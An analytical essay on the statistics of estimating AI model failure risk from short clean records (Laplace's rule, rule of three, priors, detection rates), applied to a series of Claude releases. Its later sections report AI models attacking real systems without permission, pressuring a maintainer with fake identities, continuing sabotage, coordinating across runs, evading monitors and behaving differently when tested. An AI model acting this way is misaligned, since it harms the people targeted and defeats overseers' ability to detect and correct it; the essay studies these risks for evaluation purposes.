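This objection matters less than it seems, because a tiny p has almost the same effect as zero. Replacing "never fails" with a failure probability of one in 10,000 per generation still gives an estimate of about 0.5% after twelve clean releases. One must instead defend the even chance, assigned before any release, that the developer's process practically never fails. Twelve clean releases multiply the odds of "never fails" against the uniform alternative by only thirteen. Someone who began with 10% on "never fails"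 would put the next model's chance of failure at 2.9%, and someone who began with 1% would put it at 6.3%, close to Laplace's figure.

The estimate also depends on the alternative to the law, and a more optimistic alternative can lead to a higher failure probability after a clean record. Suppose that a person keeps half the prior on "never fails" but makes the other half more optimistic by adding one imaginary clean release to the uniform distribution. Their estimated failure probability for the first release falls from 25% to 16.7%. After twelve clean releases, however, a formula derived by Wagenmakers and colleagues gives the next release a failure probability of 1/120, or 0.8%, which is higher than Haldane's 0.5%. The clean record is weaker evidence that the process never fails because the optimistic alternative had a 1/7 chance of producing it, compared with 1/13 for the uniform one.

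### The case against equal ignorance

Defenders of the uniform prior usually appealed to the principle of indifference, under which alternatives are equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. Critics replied that the resulting probabilities depend on how one lists the alternatives.

Boole made this point in 1854 by treating every sequence of outcomes, instead of every total, as equally likely. Thirteen generations have 8,192 possible sequences. One has no failures and thirteen have exactly one, so exactly one failure is thirteen times as probable as none. By the urn formula for a line of thirteen, the chance that the last generation fails after twelve clean ones is then 13/(13 + 13), or one half, the same as before any generation was observed. Ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer equally likely totals, which give 7.1%, to equally likely sequences, which give 50%.

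The number of categories causes a similar problem. Laplace and De Morgan both extended the rule to trials with t possible outcomes, where an outcome seen m times in n trials has a chance of (m + 1)/(n + t) on the next. If the record distinguishes clean releases, minor failures and serious failures, then after twelve clean releases each kind of failure has a chance of 1/15, for a total of 2/15, or 13.3%. Splitting failure into two categories nearly doubles the estimate without any new evidence. Counting more releases as separate trials would lower it, since n is in the denominator.

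Keynes objected that the uniform prior gives any event a probability of one half before the first trial. The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons had defended such even odds for statements we do not understand at all. Keynes asked whether someone who knew no Arabic should then give every statement in Arabic a probability of one half. For AI models, the uniform prior would give the first release an even chance of causing a deadly accident, and the same chance of causing any other given disaster.

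In 1907 the statistician Karl Pearson tried to justify the uniform prior empirically, arguing that, in practical experience, unknown proportions do not cluster around any particular value. Keynes disagreed in 1921. He thought it preposterous to suppose that the share of people with red hair is as likely to be above a half as below it. Most specific features are rare, so their proportions plainly cluster near zero. If Keynes was right, a prior for a specific and severe kind of failure should put most of its weight on low values of p, as the last two priors in the table do.

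The German philosopher Johannes von Kries, another critic, proposed a stricter principle in 1886, that alternatives are equally probable if we have positive knowledge about them and that knowledge bears equally on each. Zabell regards this as only a partial step toward the one position he finds satisfactory, that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so. On that view, the uniform prior is one possible opinion among many, and anyone who uses it has to defend it like any other.

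In 1924 W. E. Johnson derived Laplace's rule from exchangeability and a postulate that all totals are equally probable. He came to doubt that postulate and replaced it with a weaker one, under which the chance of an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred, m, and the number of trials, n. With t possible outcomes, this chance is (m + k)/(n + tk), where k can be any positive number and Johnson's postulates don't determine its value. Laplace's rule sets k to 1, and Jeffreys's prior for two outcomes corresponds to k = ½.

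### Is one in fourteen a ceiling?

A common defence of the rule is that its probabilities are, if anything, too low. Price had stressed that such calculations assume total ignorance of nature, and Laplace's remark about the sunrise implied that real knowledge would raise the odds. De Morgan generalised the point in 1847, writing that the rule's probabilities are "merely minima, which may be augmented by other sources of knowledge". He had in mind the belief that uniform laws govern phenomena, which lets even one instance of a new kind count as strong evidence. On this view, after twelve clean releases of an AI model, 13/14 would be the lowest reasonable probability that the thirteenth is clean, so the probability that it fails would be at most 1/14.

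Whether De Morgan's claim is true depends on the background knowledge. For an exchangeable line of thirteen, the urn formula, w₁/(13w₀ + w₁), gives at most 1/14 if and only if w₁, the initial probability of exactly one failure, is no greater than w₀, the initial probability of none. The claim therefore holds for people who initially thought a perfect line at least as likely as a line with a single failure.

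That condition is easy to accept for sunrises but may fail for AI models. Suppose someone has studied comparable technologies and concludes that each generation has roughly a 20% chance of producing the failure in question. They hold this view about as firmly as if they had seen 4 failures in 20 trials. Twelve clean releases lower their estimate to 4/32, or 12.5%, which is still well above Laplace's figure.

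In extreme cases, a clean record can make failure on the next trial more likely, as it did for the insurer who knew that exactly one of two releases had caused an incident. The English logician John Venn used such cases to object to Laplace's rule in the nineteenth century, and Zabell points out that de Finetti's general formula of 1937 covers them.

All of this assumes that the person still judges the thirteen generations exchangeable. Knowledge specific to the thirteenth model can break exchangeability. Neither the rule nor the test with w₀ and w₁ then applies, and 1/14 is neither an upper nor a lower bound for a developer with that knowledge. Similarly, an astronomer who saw a large object heading for the Earth would no longer take Laplace's odds as a minimum for tomorrow's sunrise. Anthropic was in a similar but milder position when it judged Mythos Preview riskier than its predecessors.

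## Upper bounds when no failure has been seen

People who do not want to choose a prior can instead calculate an upper bound on p, the value above which twelve clean releases would be surprising. If p were 15%, all twelve would be clean about one time in seven, and if p were 30%, about one time in 72. By convention, the upper bound is usually the value of p that would give twelve clean releases a 5% chance.

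### The exact bound

For independent generations with the same p, the chance of n clean releases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For twelve releases with no failures, 0.05^(1/12) is 0.779, so the upper bound on the failure probability p is 1 − 0.779, or 22.1%. The bound is wrong if p is higher than that, but then the chance of seeing no failures in twelve releases would be less than 5%. If the releases have different failure probabilities, the bound applies to their average.

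This is the zero-failure case of a method that the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. For a record with s failures, their method finds the value of p at which s or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. With one failure in twelve, the equation becomes

(1 − p)¹² + 12p(1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05,

and the bound rises from 22.1% to about 34%.

### The rule of three

The rule of three replaces the twelfth root with a division, which is easier to do mentally. Taking logarithms in the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n.

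For twelve releases, the rule of three (3/n) gives an upper bound of 25% on the failure probability p. This is too high because the rule replaces −ln(1 − p) with p, which is smaller, and the gap widens as p grows. The rule overstates the exact bound by less than 1% at 300 trials and by 13% at twelve, and at two trials it gives an impossible 150%.

The rule of three became popular through a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", although the statistician T. A. Louis had published on the same problem two years earlier. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no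 reaction. By the rule, the upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. If the two agents were equally dangerous, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reaction in 167 patients.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), written partly for surgeons, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series had reported a vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bounds on the risk of such an injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. One report had called its technique the method of choice. Eypasch and colleagues thought this premature or even irresponsible on the evidence of a single study.

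*A Look at the Rule of Three* (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) examines how well the rule works in small samples and proposes alternatives, including a Bayesian one. Under a uniform prior, the posterior probability that p exceeds a value x after n clean trials is (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹, so the 95% credible bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/(n + 1). For twelve clean releases, the credible bound is 20.6% and the approximation gives 23.1%. If the prior instead adds one imaginary failure and b imaginary clean releases, the approximation becomes 3/(n + b).

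Browne and Eddings (2002), in *Letters to the Editor*, each suggested another way to treat a record with no failures. Browne found by trial and error that 3/(n + 1.7) stays within about 1% of the exact bound for three or more trials. He misprinted the exact formula, with 0.95 in place of 0.05, which would give a bound of 0.4% for twelve releases. Winkler and his co-authors corrected the error in their reply and noted that it supported Browne's remark that few people outside statistics know the formula.

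### Why the figures differ

The gap between 25% and 22.1% is approximation error, which an exact calculation removes. The further drop to 20.6% comes from the uniform prior, which has the same effect on the bound as one more clean release.

As in the example of the single sunrise, only the credible bound has a 95% probability of lying above p. For the confidence bound, 95% is how often the procedure would give a bound above p if it were repeated many times. Eddings offered a third reading that needs neither a prior nor imaginary repetitions. If p is 22.1%, a record with no failures is one-twentieth as probable as it would be if p were zero.

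Other priors lead to very different credible bounds.

| Method | Formula or prior | Bound after twelve clean releases |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | 3/n | 25.0% |
| Exact confidence bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/n) | 22.1% |
| Browne's approximation | 3/(n + 1.7) | 21.9% |
| Credible bound | Uniform prior | 20.6% |
| Credible bound | Jeffreys's prior | 14.5% |
| Credible bound | Haldane's prior, half on "never fails" | 2.7% |

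Winkler and colleagues argued from such differences that no prior is neutral when no failure has been seen, and that people should use what they know to choose one. For the contrast agent, they chose a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% probability that the new agent was no more than five times as dangerous. After the 167 patients, their 95% credible bound was 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule of three's figure. Most of that reduction came from assuming that the new agent resembled the old one.

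### How many clean releases a low bound takes

Solving the exact formula for n gives the length of record that a developer would need. The last column assumes four releases a year.

| Upper bound on p (95%) | Releases needed, none failing | Releases needed, one failing | Years for the clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 7 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 75 |
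| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 749 |

Recent work on AI testing uses the same numbers for trials that take far fewer resources than a model release. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29, 299 and 2,995 clean trials and adds that "a bound is not a measurement". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a similar table for software from the international safety standard IEC 61508. The table calls for about 3/p failure-free demands at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%.

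The guarantee behind these numbers assumes that someone fixed the number of trials in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the 2,995 for a detector of AI-written text, warns that auditors who let the results decide when to stop need a different procedure. People who cite a developer's record have rarely fixed the number of trials in advance. The guarantee still holds if the record is clean and they would stop quoting the bound at the first failure, because the bound can fall below the true p only after a clean run that had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It fails if they restart the count after each failure, since even a bad process will eventually produce twelve clean releases in a row.

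### How 22% and 7% can both be right

Laplace's rule gives the thirteenth release a 7.1% chance of failure, which is an average over the possible values of p, while the exact bound of 22.1% is an upper limit on p.

With a uniform prior, the same posterior distribution gives both an average failure probability and an upper bound. After twelve releases with no failures, the average is 7.1% and the 95% credible bound is 20.6%. The median is 5.2%, lower than the average because the distribution has a long tail of higher values. A longer record without failures would lower both the average and the bound, but the bound would stay at about three times the average.

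Using an upper bound where a calculation needs an average can produce an error in the very direction a cautious person wants to avoid. Winkler and his co-authors became interested in the subject when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, after some 13,000 healthy babies had correctly tested negative. The rule of three put the upper bound on the false-positive rate at 3 in 13,000. Using this "conservative" figure as the rate made the chance that she had the disorder about 2%, lower than the roughly 5% they got from the average of their posterior, 1 in 14,000.

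*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that multiplying upper bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose a disaster requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each has passed twelve trials. The 95% upper bound on each safeguard's failure probability is 22.1%. Multiplying the two bounds gives 4.9%, but calculating a 95% bound directly for the probability that both fail gives only 1.4%.

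Comparing developers by their upper bounds can be misleading. A developer with six releases and no failures has an upper bound of 39%, compared with 22% for one with twelve, but this difference comes only from the number of releases and is not evidence that the first developer's models are more dangerous.

### Small samples in language-model evaluation

Researchers who test language models on a few dozen questions face the same problem. The usual error bar is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed failure rate and n is the number of questions. With no failures, the error bar has zero width, as if the true rate were known to be exactly zero. Bootstrapping, which draws new samples from the observed results, has the same defect because every sample from twelve clean releases is clean.

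In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 sets of test results with between 3 and 100 questions each. The usual 95% intervals, based on the central limit theorem, contained the true rate too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. They recommend either Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior or the Wilson interval, an older formula whose interval does not shrink to zero width when no failures are seen. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval wider than necessary. Their simulations drew the true rates from the uniform distribution that the Bayesian intervals assume, which favours those intervals, but the Bayesian intervals generally performed at least as well as the usual ones when the true rates came from other distributions. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval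 for AI agents, with as few as three runs per task.

For twelve clean releases, the upper ends of the two-sided 95% intervals are 24.2% for Wilson, 24.7% for the Bayesian interval and 26.5% for Clopper–Pearson. They exceed the one-sided bounds because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Wilson's formula is accurate on average, but a regulator may want a guarantee for every value of p. After twelve clean releases, Wilson's one-sided 95% upper bound is 18.4%. If p were 20%, twelve clean releases would occur with probability 6.9%, so the bound would be too low more often than the nominal 5%. The exact bound avoids this but is somewhat higher.

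Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. His software reports no statistics for fewer than 15, so it would report none for a record of twelve releases. That cut-off reflects the wider range of methods the software covers. The exact bound is valid for any number of trials, but with only a few it is too high to be very useful.

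A short clean record also does little to distinguish one low failure rate from another, though it is some evidence against a very unreliable process. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean test shifts the odds between a harm rate and half that rate. It takes 458 clean prompts to cut the odds of 1% against 0.5% by a factor of ten. By the same formula, twelve clean releases cut the odds of 10% against 5% roughly in half but lower the odds of 1% against 0.5% by only 6%.

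Even if the chance of failure per trial is low, the chance of at least one failure over many trials may not be. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that must pass four milestones to complete a dangerous task and has missed each milestone in all ten tests of it. If the agent must return to the start after every miss, this record gives 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports this bound for only ten attempts.

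### An even chance of lasting as long again

Software engineers met the problem of long failure-free runs decades before language models. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what one can conclude about a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant unknown rate λ, so that the chance of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt), and gave every value of λ equal weight beforehand. The posterior density of λ is then t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging over it gives

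P(no failure for a further t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running for another year without one. Laplace's rule is the counterpart for separate trials. After twelve releases without a failure, it gives an even chance that the next thirteen will also have none. The exact confidence bound allows for a worse outcome. If p were at its limit of 22.1%, the next twelve releases would have a 95% chance of including a failure.

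Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Starting from a flat prior, an observer would have to watch a system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to conclude that it has an even chance of surviving another billion.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that the flat prior is rather unrealistic, and checked whether a more confident one would help. In one of their examples, an engineer has seen 1,000 hours without failure and wants to conclude that the program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The engineer would need to have given it a 46% chance before the test began, so the test would add only four percentage points.

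They then applied Laplace's rule to the record of a development method, counting each product built with it as one trial, much as each model generation is one trial in a developer's record. With the usual small number of past products, they found a significant probability that the next one would miss its target. They thought even this was probably optimistic, since the products might not be similar enough to count as trials of the same thing.

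Daniels and Tudor reject the assumption of a constant chance of failure for most software. They describe a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run. After 65,535 runs without a failure, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its failure probability at 0.005%, but the next run is certain to fail. They also hold that the count of failure-free runs has to restart from zero with each new version of a program.

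### Graded scores and the worst of thirteen

Recording only whether each generation failed discards information if evaluators have a score for each model, such as the share of test runs in which it took a forbidden action. Suppose the twelve earlier models and the newest one all have such scores, no two scores are equal, and the thirteen scores are exchangeable. Each model is then equally likely to have the worst score, so the chance that the newest model has it is 1/13, or about 7.7%.

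If the models' scores are exchangeable, the chance that the newest model scores worse than all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1). This holds whatever the distribution of the scores, and it requires neither a prior nor an infinite sequence of models. After nineteen models, a developer could promise that its next model will do no worse than the worst so far, and the promise would have a 95% chance of being kept. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below 5% takes 59 releases without a failure, but that is a claim about the process that produces the models, whereas the promise concerns a single score.

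Before anyone has seen the scores, the newest model has a 1/13 chance of doing worse than all of the first twelve. That chance is lower if the worst of the twelve turns out to be extremely bad, and higher if all twelve are unusually good.

The same limitation prevents the argument from replacing Laplace's rule for records of failures and clean releases. Before the first release, the chance that the thirteenth generation will be the only one of the first thirteen to fail is at most 1/13 for any exchangeable line. After twelve clean releases, exchangeability alone sets no limit on the chance that the thirteenth fails. Under Boole's assumption that all sequences are equally likely, that chance is one half.

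An argument from ranks also gives an even chance, like Littlewood and Strigini's, but doesn't need their flat prior. Among 24 exchangeable scores with no ties, the worst is as likely to fall in the first twelve as in the last twelve. A developer with twelve scored models therefore has an even chance that one of its next twelve will be worse than any it has released so far. Ranks don't show how much worse. If the previous worst rate was forbidden actions in 1.9% of test runs, the new worst could be 2% or 60% with the same ranks.

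## Choosing the trials, the failures and the releases that count

Every formula so far uses two counts, the number of trials and the number of failures. For the invented developer, these were given as twelve and zero. Anyone who cites a real developer's history has to decide which models belong in the record and what counts as a failure, and ask how hard anyone looked for failures. These decisions can change the answer about as much as the choice of prior.

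### A record of twelve Claude models

Anthropic has released enough Claude models to show the problem. Between November 2025 and October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published three studies of alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend. They covered twelve Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Mythos 5.2, which came later, would be the thirteenth. The list omits some Claude models, but using AISI's selection at least prevents whoever is counting from picking only models that scored well.

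Suppose that a failure is a catastrophe in which a model acts against its instructions and kills many people or does damage on that scale. This definition leaves out harm that a person does with a model's help. Neither AISI nor Anthropic reports such a catastrophe, so all twelve models count as having no failures.

Now suppose that a failure is any documented case of a model acting without permission against real people or computer systems. Opus 4.6 fails because an early version committed one of the four break-ins Anthropic has disclosed. Mythos 5 fails because of its actions in a cybersecurity challenge that AISI set seven models in July 2026, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the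 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it.

Two failures in twelve generations give a Laplace figure of 3/14, or 21.4%, three times the figure for catastrophes. The true count may be higher, because *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic found similar problems in incidents involving other deployed Claude models. Each further generation with a failure would add 7.1 percentage points.

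One can also dispute the two marks. Both incidents happened during tests, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity elsewhere, so a definition limited to ordinary use would remove both marks. A definition that required actual harm would remove the mark for Mythos 5, but only because a human maintainer noticed the malicious code and rejected it.

It is hard to believe that Mythos 5 made an honest mistake, even though it had described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the situation in a simulation, adding up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer and the internet were real. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that attacking would harm a real person. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

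A third possible definition counts harmful acts in simulations. In April 2026 AISI reported on whether four of the Claude models would sabotage research on AI safety. None did so unprompted, but all except Opus 4.7 sometimes continued sabotage that was already under way. Depending on which behaviour counts as failure, the four models have no failures or three, and Laplace's rule gives the next model a 17% or 67% chance of failing. In the October study, five Claude models worked through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. All but Opus 5.5 tried at least once to deliver malicious code to an outsider, at rates from 0.3% to 60%. If continuing sabotage counts, seven of the nine models in the two studies fail.

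| Definition of failure | Models | Failures | Laplace's figure for the next model | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 12 | 0 | 7.1% | 22.1% |
| Unsanctioned action against real people or systems | 12 | 2 (at least) | 21.4% | 43.8% |
| Harmful act in a simulated test | 9 | 7 | 72.7% | 95.9% |

A defender and a critic of Anthropic who had both read the incident reports could each choose a definition that suited their case. Fixing the definition before counting prevents this. The definition in the middle row of the table doesn't meet this requirement because it was suggested by the incidents, so it is a fair test only of the models that came afterwards.

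### Cutting generations into smaller pieces

A developer could also lengthen its record by counting smaller releases. If each of the twelve clean generations in the invented example consisted of three point releases, such as versions 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, there would be 36 clean trials, and Laplace's rule would give the next point release a failure probability of 1/38, or 2.6%.

This looks much better than 7.1%, but it refers to one point release. The next generation consists of three, and by the formula for a run of future trials, the chance that all three are clean is 37/40. The chance of at least one failure in the generation is therefore 3/40, or 7.5%, close to the original 1/14. With m point releases per generation, the figure is

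m/(13m + 1),

which never exceeds 1/13, or 7.7%, however large m becomes. The exact confidence bound does not change at all. It is 8.0% for one point release, which compounds to 22.1% over three. Slicing misleads only if someone quotes the figure for a slice as the figure for a generation.

As the slices shrink, the number of trials drops out and only the length of the record remains. Jaime Sevilla and Ege Erdil proposed a time-invariant form of Laplace's rule in 2022 that works with elapsed time in this way. If a record of length T contains s failures, and every failure rate was equally plausible beforehand, the chance of no failure for a further time t is

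(T/(T + t))ˢ⁺¹.

With no failures, this is the formula Littlewood and Strigini used for software. A developer with three years without a failure has a 1/13 chance of one in the next quarter, whether we divide those years into generations, months or days. With two failures in the three years, the chance is 1 − (12/13)³, or 21.3%, again close to the 21.4% from counting generations.

In a small slice, it is also easy to mistake connected events for separate trials. AISI ran its July challenge 43 times with Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of those runs (21%). In one run, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Agents in later runs found and used these. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence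 about the underlying rate than nine independent failures would be.

### Years as trials

In 2021 Tom Davidson used a generalised rule of succession to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method. In its simplest version, each calendar year since the Dartmouth Conference of 1956, often regarded as the start of AI research, is one trial. The arrival of AGI corresponds to a failure in a record of releases.

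Laplace's rule would have given the people at Dartmouth a 50% chance of AGI within a year and 91% within ten. Davidson avoided this by letting the forecaster choose two numbers. One is f, the probability of AGI on the first trial. The other is v, the number of imaginary successes, which controls how slowly the estimate falls as trials pass without AGI. After n such trials, the probability for the next is

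v/(v/f + n).

This is the beta-prior rule again, with *v* imaginary successes and *v*/*f* imaginary trials in all.

Davidson based f on the history of other ambitious technologies and of mathematical conjectures, and mostly set v to 1. With calendar years as trials, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4%, which implies that f was about 1/300. (Epoch AI's summary gives f itself as 4%, but that would have led to a forecast of about 14%.)

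He also defined trials in other ways. The estimate rose to 8% when a trial was a 1% increase in the total research done so far, and to 15% when a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system.

Moving from years to computing power has this effect because it changes how much of the evidence falls in each period. A year in which the largest amount of computing power triples contains about 110 trials, while a year in which it grows by 10% contains about ten. Cutting years into months would not have had the same effect, since one can lower f to match.

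All three versions assume that p is the same in every trial. The usual objection is that an invention has essentially no chance of success until its prerequisites exist. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb, and their failures would have been no evidence about the chance of success in the 1870s. A constant p is easier to defend over a short period of work, such as testing one filament after another. Davidson recognised that the assumption becomes absurd if counting starts in antiquity, and he gave less weight to years with a smaller population or economy. One of his extensions also dropped the constant p by treating AGI as several tasks that all have to succeed.

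A record of AI models should similarly start with the first generation that could have produced the failure. If the first six of twelve generations lacked the ability to break into outside systems, the fact that they didn't do so is no evidence about whether a more able model would try. Leaving out those six generations raises Laplace's figure from 7.1% to 12.5% and the upper bound from 22% to 39%.

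When Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 stopped short of an attack in the October study's simulations, the reasons they wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. For Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, the reasons were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that models stopped by practical obstacles might attack more often where attacking is easier. A clean mark that depends on such an obstacle is therefore poor evidence about a successor that can get past it.

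### How much use each generation gets

Counting generations equally also ignores how much people use each one. Suppose failures arise from rare circumstances and every use of any generation carries the same small risk. Total use is then the natural measure of the record and can replace time in the formula T/(T + t). If the next generation gets as much use as all earlier generations combined, its chance of having no failures is one half.

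Such growth is less extreme than it may sound, because use only has to double with each generation for the thirteenth to get about as much as the first twelve combined.

| Growth in use per generation | Chance that the thirteenth fails after twelve clean generations |
|---|---|
| None | 7.7% |
| 10% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 33.5% |
| 100% | 50.0% |

How the trials are divided could not account for differences this large. They arise because the thirteenth generation takes more risks than earlier generations did, though each risk is no greater.

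The calculation assumes that use of an old model is evidence about a new one, which the dice factory example gave reason to doubt. Whether to count trials by generation or by use depends on how the failure comes about. If training leaves a flaw in one model that shows up in any substantial use, the generation is the better unit. If the failure depends on an unusual request or an unlucky combination of events, use is the better unit, provided the models respond to such events in much the same way. Many actual failures probably need both a flaw in the model and a situation that brings it out.

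Unequal use also affects the marks already in the record. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview when it introduced the model in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. The model's clean mark is therefore weaker evidence, and so is a clean mark from a short test. At Mythos 5.1's attack rate of 0.3%, an evaluator who ran only 100 simulations would have had a 26% chance of seeing an attack, and would probably have marked the model clean.

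### Models that developers hold back

A record of releases leaves out models that a developer trained but never released. The fears that Mills reported among staff in November 2026 were about such models. Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. People at the companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use. Some unreleased models had already been involved in serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

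How much the omission matters depends on what one wants to predict. If a developer releases only models that pass its safety checks, and will apply equally good checks to the next one, past releases may be a fair guide to the next release, but they are not a fair guide to the next model it trains. Suppose it trained fifteen models, released twelve without a failure and held back three that had caused serious incidents internally. Laplace's rule gives the next release a failure probability of 1/14, or 7.1%, but gives the next trained model 4/17, or 23.5%.

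The second figure matters because developers use models before releasing them and never release some of them. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased research version of Claude. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A record of releases also depends on the checks that models must pass before release. Suppose one trained model in five is certain to cause a failure if released, the rest are harmless, and the checks stop nine in ten of the dangerous ones. About 2.4% of releases are then dangerous, and the chance of twelve clean releases in a row is 74%. If later models become better at passing the checks, and only half the dangerous ones are stopped, the share of dangerous releases rises to 11%. This happens even though the developer's training is no worse, and the twelve earlier clean releases provide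 no evidence of the change. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick people.

### Failures that go unnoticed

A clean mark means only that nobody has found a failure. If a generation fails with probability p and each failure is found with probability d, the chance of a found failure is d × p. The 22.1% bound from twelve clean marks then applies to d × p, so the bound on p is 22.1% divided by d. If only half of failures are found, the bound on p is 44%.

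| Share of failures that come to light | 95% upper bound on p | Probability that the next generation fails, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| All | 22.1% | 7.1% |
| Three quarters | 29.5% | 9.5% |
| Half | 44.2% | 14.3% |
| A quarter | 88.4% | 26.3% |
| A tenth | None | 39.8% |

If fewer than about 22% of failures are detected, twelve clean marks set no limit on p. As that share falls further, the last column moves toward 50%, the value the uniform prior gives before any release.

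Nobody knows d for AI models, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) offers a little evidence. The company's first search covered about 141,000 test transcripts and found three of the four break-ins now known. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This wider search found all four known incidents and no others of similar severity.

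That is reassuring, but four successes are also a short record. If the known incidents are a fair sample, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the wider search would miss an incident is 53%. They may well not be, because incidents someone has already found are probably easier to find than the rest.

AISI discovered the July incident partly by luck. Three days after the misconduct began, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, which hides the origin of internet traffic. No monitor was checking the runs for actions outside the task. AISI has since begun to audit earlier evaluations for similar behaviour, and some older models now recorded as clean could be changed to failures. In separate work on models that cheat in cybersecurity tests, AISI described its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

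A model's own reasoning can also hide a failure. When Mythos 5 misbehaved in one of Anthropic's own incidents, it justified its actions with invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that this reasoning made the actions look acceptable, so Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged them. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor models are weakening. If d falls from one generation to the next, a record can stay clean while the models get worse.

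Evaluators face a related difficulty with models that suspect a test. AISI found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider the possibility without believing it or acting on it. In the worst case, though, a model would never misbehave in runs where it had considered the possibility, and only about four of 100 test runs would be informative. If it misbehaved in 5% of the other runs, the evaluator would have a 19% chance of seeing any misbehaviour, compared with over 99% for a model that never thought about tests.

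Anthropic's measurements suggest that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that researchers examined the internal states of Mythos 5.2 and found that treating the situation as a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

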